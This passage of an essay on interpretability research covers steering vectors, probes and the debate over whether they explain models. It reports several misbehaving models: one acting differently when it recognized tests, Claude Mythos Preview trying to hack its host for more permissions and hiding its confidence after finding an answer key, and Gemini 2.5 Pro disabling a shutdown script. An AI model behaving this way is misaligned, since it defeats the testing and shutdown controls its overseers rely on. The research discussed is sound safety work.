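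Stronger steering didn't solve the problem. With every method, a larger push made the model follow instructions less well.

The low score for sparse autoencoders is open to dispute. An automatic system labelled the directions they learned, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels probably explain part of the result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the directions in the larger Gemma 2 model using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a direction "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts that users had tagged "baseball".

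With the new labels, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. It still scored below prompting overall, but almost matched it on the rating for including the concept. The comparison is generous to steering because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a direction and a label from each site, and the simpler labels raised the score for prompting too. They describe steering as a controlled way to damage a model, more useful for checking what a direction represents than for running a product.

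### Steering along a curve

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, which can cut across the circles that months and weekdays form. If January is at (1, 0) and July is at (−1, 0), the straight path between them passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. A path around the circle passes through the months in between.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following the curve gives better results. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The experiment had four steps:

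1. Average the activations in layer 28, near the end of the model, over all questions with the same answer. This gives one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these points.
3. Do the same for the model's outputs, where each point is a list of probabilities for the possible answers.
4. Compare the distances between pairs of answers on the two curves.

For the outputs, they first took the square root of every probability. The straight-line distance between two lists p and q is then proportional to a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the Hellinger distance:

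d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

They then steered the model from one answer to another by replacing its activation with each of 50 points along the curve, and separately with each of 50 points along the straight line between the same ends. They used a "departure" score to measure how far the resulting outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs.

| Task | Match with output distances, along the curve | Match with output distances, straight line | Departure, steering along the curve | Departure, steering in a straight line |
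|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The first two columns are correlations. Those for letters and ages are less remarkable than they look, because the team fitted both curves through the answers in their known order. Distances along any two open curves through the same sequence of points will agree closely if the points are fairly evenly spaced. However, the low figures for straight lines show that the activations lie on a strongly bent path.

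The steering results are better evidence. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from each answer to the next, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day or month. Departures were on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve.

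The team also worked backwards, choosing a path along the curve of normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. They did not require those activations to lie on the activation curve. When the concept was months of the year, the activation curve accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the path they found, compared with 32 percent for a straight line. The match was weakest when the concept was age, at 47 percent for the curve and 24 percent for the line.

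The same pattern appeared in less familiar settings. In one, the prompt was a long list of the words visited by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid with a word in each square. Using a fitted surface, the team could move the model's predictions horizontally across the grid without also moving them up or down. In another, a small video model predicted the position of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line produced blurred cars, while steering along the curve moved a single car steadily up the hill.

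Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the unreliability other researchers found comes from assuming that activation space is flat, but their experiments don't test this directly. Both of their paths begin and end at the same two activations, so they differ only in the middle, and a user who wants the answer to be Friday can go straight to the end. The questions were also very simple, since each answer was a single word that named the concept itself, and the researchers knew the order of the answers before they fitted the curve. Nobody knows the equivalent order for flattery or refusal, or whether those have a curve at all. The team leaves such concepts, and answers longer than one token, to future work.

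### A concept that could be read but didn't control choices

Gamblers tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) used this effect in *Representation Without Control* to test whether a model's choices depend on a concept that a probe can read.

Researchers built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled. The direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including some written by a different language model, so the concept could be read from inside the model.

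The direction did not reliably predict the size of bets once Walsh and Barkett adjusted for other differences between the prompts, such as their subject, the size of the sums and whether they described a gain or a loss. Before the adjustment, bets were larger by about 84 Swiss francs for each standard deviation towards "settled". The adjustment reduced this to 5 francs, which was not statistically significant.

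Steering had no clear effect. The test used 648 prompts, each asking the model for a bet of 1 to 1,000 francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. A push towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on its strength, and a push towards "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero in every case. If the direction controlled the bets, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

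A null result like this is convincing only if the same steering can change something else. To check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as open or settled. Steering raised the share labelled "settled" from 14 to 20 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12 percent. Both changes were in the expected direction but small, and only 52 percent of the model's labels were correct even without steering. Some of the prompts also contained the instructions twice. So the direction may not affect bets, or the steering may have been too weak or in the wrong place to affect much. Either way, the probe's accuracy did not indicate that steering would fail.

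### Directions that reverse during a conversation

If a model has a direction for factual statements, a company could monitor it and interrupt any conversation in which the model seems to be saying something false. This works only if the direction keeps the same meaning throughout the conversation.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell right from wrong answers to yes–no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. At first, telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the probe's readings. The team therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that the probe had to track the facts whichever answer the model had been told to give.

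They then inserted existing conversations into the prompt as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. They measured

margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

which is positive when the probe ranks the answers correctly. For general science questions, the margin stayed positive throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative, which means the probe now rated the wrong answers as more factual.

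The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, chakra conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Lampinen's team thinks the direction follows the role the model is playing. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story on a similar theme, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and mostly absent in one with 4 billion. A probe that passes its tests on a small model may therefore fail on a large one.

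The monitoring company's probe would work on ordinary questions but fail on claims that the conversation had led the model to make, which are the ones the company most needs to catch.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, at the token just before the answer, and steering along it made the model more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it still worked as intended. A vector that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. They studied only a few conversations, chosen to be dramatic, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also note that the steering test used a different direction from the probe's, so it doesn't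 show whether the model's answers depend on the direction the probe uses.

### Audits and live traffic

AI companies have nevertheless begun to use directions in decisions about real products. Anthropic describes one case in the system card, or safety report, that it published with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model often recognized that it was being tested and behaved unusually well when it did, which made its good test results hard to interpret.

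Anthropic therefore repeated some of the tests while steering the model away from directions associated with recognizing a test. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. The company concluded that test recognition could not fully explain why the model behaved better than earlier ones. It released the model and said its tests needed to be more realistic. The steering results were one piece of evidence among many, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have decided differently without them.

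An audit like this can tolerate some unreliability, because it needs only a change in the average over many tests. But steering may suppress only part of what the model represents about being tested, which would make the model look safer than it is. Strong steering can also damage the model's behaviour in general, which would make it look worse.

A probe on live traffic only needs to detect something, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, so it is useful even if the model's answer doesn't depend on the direction the probe reads. It also takes little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations.

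Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs worked poorly when prompts changed from short to long. Better designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across different kinds of conversation. The most cost-effective system combined probes with a language model that checks for misuse. Following this work, Google put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini.

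Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar system, in which lightweight classifiers screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more computing power. Linear probes on the model's activations help reduce the computation needed. The complete system used about a fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran the second check on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of requests in production traffic.

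## Does geometric insight count as understanding a model?

A company can screen its traffic with a probe without knowing how its model arrives at an answer. Sceptics think geometric findings in general are like this, and that people who mistake them for understanding will trust models they shouldn't. Their argument has four steps:

1. Geometry shows which words, texts or concepts a vector is associated with.
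2. Associations don't reveal the computation, meaning what the model does with the vector.
3. Without the computation, nobody can predict how the model will behave in new situations.
4. Geometric insight therefore can't make a model safe to deploy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present much of this argument in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers knew the full meaning of every number in the program and could predict with some confidence what changing it would do. Interpretability researchers are more like biochemists who suspect that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say the field has less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep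 Blue's engineers had, though they admit they didn't calculate this figure.

They support the research and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. Interpretability researchers don't claim to understand language models fully either, so the dispute is about how valuable a partial understanding is. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false.

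### From association to computation

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one success that goes beyond finding associations. A small Llama model answered 9.11 when asked which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each part of the model and trained another AI to summarize the results in English. Some of the strongest activations for this question were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

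Yudkowsky applauded because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought this way. The edit changed the answer, so the model was using these activations. The first step of the argument therefore understates what researchers can learn. But Yudkowsky noted that the same bug would be trivial to fix in a five-line program. Researchers can know roughly what millions of activations relate to without knowing everything that any one of them means.

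Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a survey of interpretability methods, recounts a 2026 case in which Anthropic investigated its model Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Directions for security risks and unsafe code were active when this happened. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive rather than safer, apparently because the model had been using them to detect risky actions and hold back.

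An invented formula shows how a correct label can lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose a model's inclination to hack is

score = 3 × persistence − 2 × risk

With both at 1, the score is 1, and suppressing "risk" raises it to 3. In another model the sign might be plus, and the same edit would lower the score from 5 to 3. "Risk" is an accurate label in both models, but we can't infer the sign from it, which supports the second step of the argument. We can find the sign by experiment, as we did here by suppressing "risk".

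Researchers can sometimes find several steps of a computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic, which Amodei runs, traced how "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". They call such a chain a circuit.

A newer method finds, for each word, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many prompts. Astral Codex Ten describes a test in which researchers asked a model about the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" became active inside the model although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced it with "China", the model answered with China's currency.

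These directions are part of a computation, so the gap in the second step can be closed. But the examples cover very little of what a model does. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

Yudkowsky set a harder test in a prediction market called *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful…*. Traders bet on whether anyone will find a pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France doesn't count, because programmers could already represent such facts. Finding map coordinates or nearest-neighbour search doesn't count either. Yudkowsky reasons that these older techniques couldn't hold a realistic conversation, so finding them inside a model doesn't explain how the model can.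 Traders at one point put the chance of success at 26 percent.

The king–queen step and the circle of months would probably fail this test. But the test measures novelty as well as understanding. If a model holds a conversation by combining a vast number of familiar operations, someone might fully explain how it does this without finding anything that would have surprised a researcher in 2006.

### Prediction from partial knowledge

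In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In an online discussion of the article, one reader objected to his repeated claim that we have no idea what goes on inside these systems. Researchers had already published partial explanations of how some networks work and how to control them. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that nobody could write by hand the algorithms that a large model has learned. Another critic replied that you can know a lot about a video game, even enough to alter your saved games, without being able to program it.

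This second critic was right that knowledge comes in degrees. Being unable to build something doesn't mean you know nothing about it. But the video game also shows what partial knowledge can lack. A player who has found the number that stores a character's money can read and change it, but still may not know what the game will do if the number is negative.

The third step of the sceptical argument is too strong, because people have predicted, without tracing how a model processes a text, that it will fail to repeat certain tokens and that some tokens can never get the highest score. Orgad and colleagues cite further examples, including work by Li and others that uses a model's internal mechanisms to predict errors on unfamiliar kinds of data.

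Knowing a system's computation doesn't guarantee that we can predict its behavior either. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have predicted its moves without running the program. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did know that it would search for good chess moves and do nothing else. Anyone who downloads an open model has its complete computation as arithmetic, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that arithmetic is the wrong level of description, like using quantum physics to explain how a car's gears let two wheels turn at different speeds.

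There is better support for a weaker version of the third step, which is that you can't tell from associations when a prediction will stop working. Lampinen's probe for factual statements passed its original tests but reversed during some conversations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Nanda's team had predicted that probes based on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data because they were easier to interpret, but they mostly didn't.

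### Enough for which decision?

Whether the fourth step holds depends on the decision someone has to make. Google DeepMind reports that in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering the model away from recognizing tests raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to about 8 percent. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

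That was enough to show that the zero might be misleading, as long as the steering itself hadn't caused the bad behaviour. Nanda's team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. The experiment still didn't show how the model would behave if it never suspected a test. Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos. Suppressing test recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody could tell whether the edit had removed 1 percent of the model's awareness or all of it. Anthropic also made the tests less obvious, which doesn't require knowing anything about directions.

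Deciding that a model is safe is much harder, because it requires showing that the model contains nothing dangerous. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in Sonnet. Searching those could reveal a problem but couldn't rule one out.

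Orgad and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics here. They say that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is mostly unsolved, even when its weights are public. So geometric insight alone doesn't establish that a model is safe, but it can give a company a good reason to delay a release or distrust a test.

### Could better understanding arrive in time?

Amodei agrees that nobody understands how these models work, and calls this almost unprecedented in the history of technology. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

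His optimism came from recent progress. A year earlier, researchers couldn't identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its circuits. Anthropic had also run an experiment in which one team hid a flaw in a model and others tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tools were necessary. Amodei himself acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value. (He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage over competitors.)

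Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, but his estimate of five to ten years for the scan means 2030 to 2035. If the AI came in 2027 and the scan in 2030, companies would be using such systems for three years without it. He recommends more research and limits on chip exports to China. He thinks the limits could give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. That wouldn't close a three-year gap by itself, but he says every advance helps, even if the scan isn't ready.

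Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. They guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and they expect each new generation of models to be harder to understand. Nanda has also become more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with him, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

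Nanda's team has several reasons for doubt. Sparse autoencoders still leave out a significant part of each activation, and the team sees no sign that this is changing. Models can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experimental results hard to interpret. Models also now use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, so there is more to explain. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts responds to a more general worry that as systems become more complex, accurate explanations of them may become too complex to be useful to people.

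By 2026 researchers had better ways to read activations, but these didn't always help them understand models better. Astral Codex Ten describes interpreters, which are language models trained to translate another model's activations into plain English. Anthropic used one when Mythos came across an answer key. The interpreter's text indicated that Mythos had chosen to report low confidence in its answer because high confidence would look suspicious. This explanation is much more informative than a label such as "deception", but the interpreter is itself a black box, and it tends to produce guesses when it can't translate the activations.

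### Judging a finding by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it leads to, using their scales of concreteness and validation. One early study described how a transformer's feed-forward layers might store information but recommended no action, so it scores low on both scales. It still helped inspire methods for editing facts in a model, which score high on both. A 2025 study also scores high on both. In it, Schut and others found vectors for new chess concepts in the program AlphaZero and used them to teach human players.

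Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives. They object to "grading on a curve", where one method looks good because it beats another. For example, if a developer wants a model to refuse more harmful requests, steering has to work better than a carefully written prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. This is a demanding test, since prompting beat every steering method in AxBench. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether a finding carries over to other models, and whether acting on it leaves unrelated abilities intact.

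The analogy result, king − man + woman ≈ queen, scores low on concreteness because it includes no recommended action. It also scores low on validation. A high share of solved analogies is evidence about the vectors, but there is no recommendation to test. The result did lead to more concrete proposals, such as deleting the gender direction. That proposal came with an exact formula, so later studies could test it, and they showed that much of the bias remained. The analogy result is therefore typical exploratory work, valuable mainly for what other people did with it.

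Glitch-token detection scores high on concreteness because it gives a developer a ranked list of tokens to check and then remove or block. Its validation is also fairly strong. Land and Bartolo confirmed their suspicions by prompting the models, and in OLMo the ranking found most of the failures with far less work than the ordinary alternative of asking the model to repeat every token. The validation would be even stronger with evidence that people encounter fewer errors after a developer removes the tokens.

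A finding can be useful in practice without explaining much. A developer can use the detector to identify tokens a model has probably never learned, but not to predict what the model will do when one appears in its input. The theories of why analogies work explain far more about how vectors get their positions, but they are much less useful to a developer.

### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

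Nanda's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough or what an improvement allowed anyone to do. Google DeepMind now recommends "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose a long-term goal and then a proxy task they can measure today that should track progress towards it.

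For example, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. The proxy task would be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers should try simple methods first and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

The simple method may not involve geometry. By only reading and rewriting text, the team found and tested the reason Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions, one to finish a set of maths problems and one to allow the shutdown. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

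Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others, who hadn't been told what it was, to find it. A claim about a direction can be tested by checking what it predicts. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting it should make the model comply. By this measure, understanding a model means being able to make predictions about it that could turn out wrong. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda added that even a true insight isn't necessarily useful, so the task also has to connect to a goal that matters.

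### What proxy tasks could miss

One objection is that people will improve the measure without getting closer to the goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test full of such statements and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at a task without advancing the goal behind it.

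That advice doesn't include a way to recognize when this has happened. Bias researchers used WEAT as a stand-in for fairness and didn't learn that it was unreliable until Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured both the vectors and the finished systems. If the goal concerns future models, nobody can measure the finished systems yet.

Others worry about missing discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have done something else if they had needed a plan to produce practical benefits within ten years. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda's team at a workshop by telling the story of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, he defends curiosity-driven research because we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful results.

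Nanda's team accepts part of this argument. It allows for open-ended exploration but suggests stopping after a set time, ideally about two weeks, to look for a task that can validate the results. It also thinks some researchers should keep working on basic science, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. Orgad and colleagues similarly want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, without requiring every study to be immediately useful.

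A two-week limit would have suited glitch tokens, which people could test as soon as they noticed them, but it would have suited the analogy result less well. Mikolov and colleagues reported that result in 2013, and a detailed theory of why the months form a circle came only in 2026. A researcher who had to show a practical benefit early might have dropped the question.

Practical measures could also crowd out understanding. Studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting it, so a project judged only by results may lose to a simpler method even if it reveals something new. The team answers that a successful prediction can count as a result. This works if funders and reviewers accept such predictions even when they have no immediate use.

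### Disagreements about evidence and about standards

Some of these disputes are about facts. Experiments can show whether a direction keeps its meaning in long conversations, and whether steering works better than prompting for a particular purpose. Over time, researchers will also learn whether they are explaining a growing share of what models do or falling behind as the models become more complex. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree sharply about this, and results over the next few years should lead at least one of them to change his view. It is also a factual question whether success on today's proxy tasks carries over to much more capable models, but the answer may come too late to help.

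Other disputes are about how much understanding is enough, and these can persist even when people agree on every measurement. Suppose a check based on a model's activations reduces the chance of a serious failure from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the harm from a failure would be 50 times the benefit of using the model, the check lowers the expected harm from 5 times the benefit to half of it, and using the model makes sense. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, the expected harm is still 10 times the benefit with the check, and the model should not be used.

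A developer removing glitch tokens can accept a high error rate, because a missed token causes a strange answer that someone can fix later. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a mistake with a superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. For him, a check that works 99 times out of 100 isn't nearly good enough. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that people could correct the mistake in time, may reasonably accept the same check.
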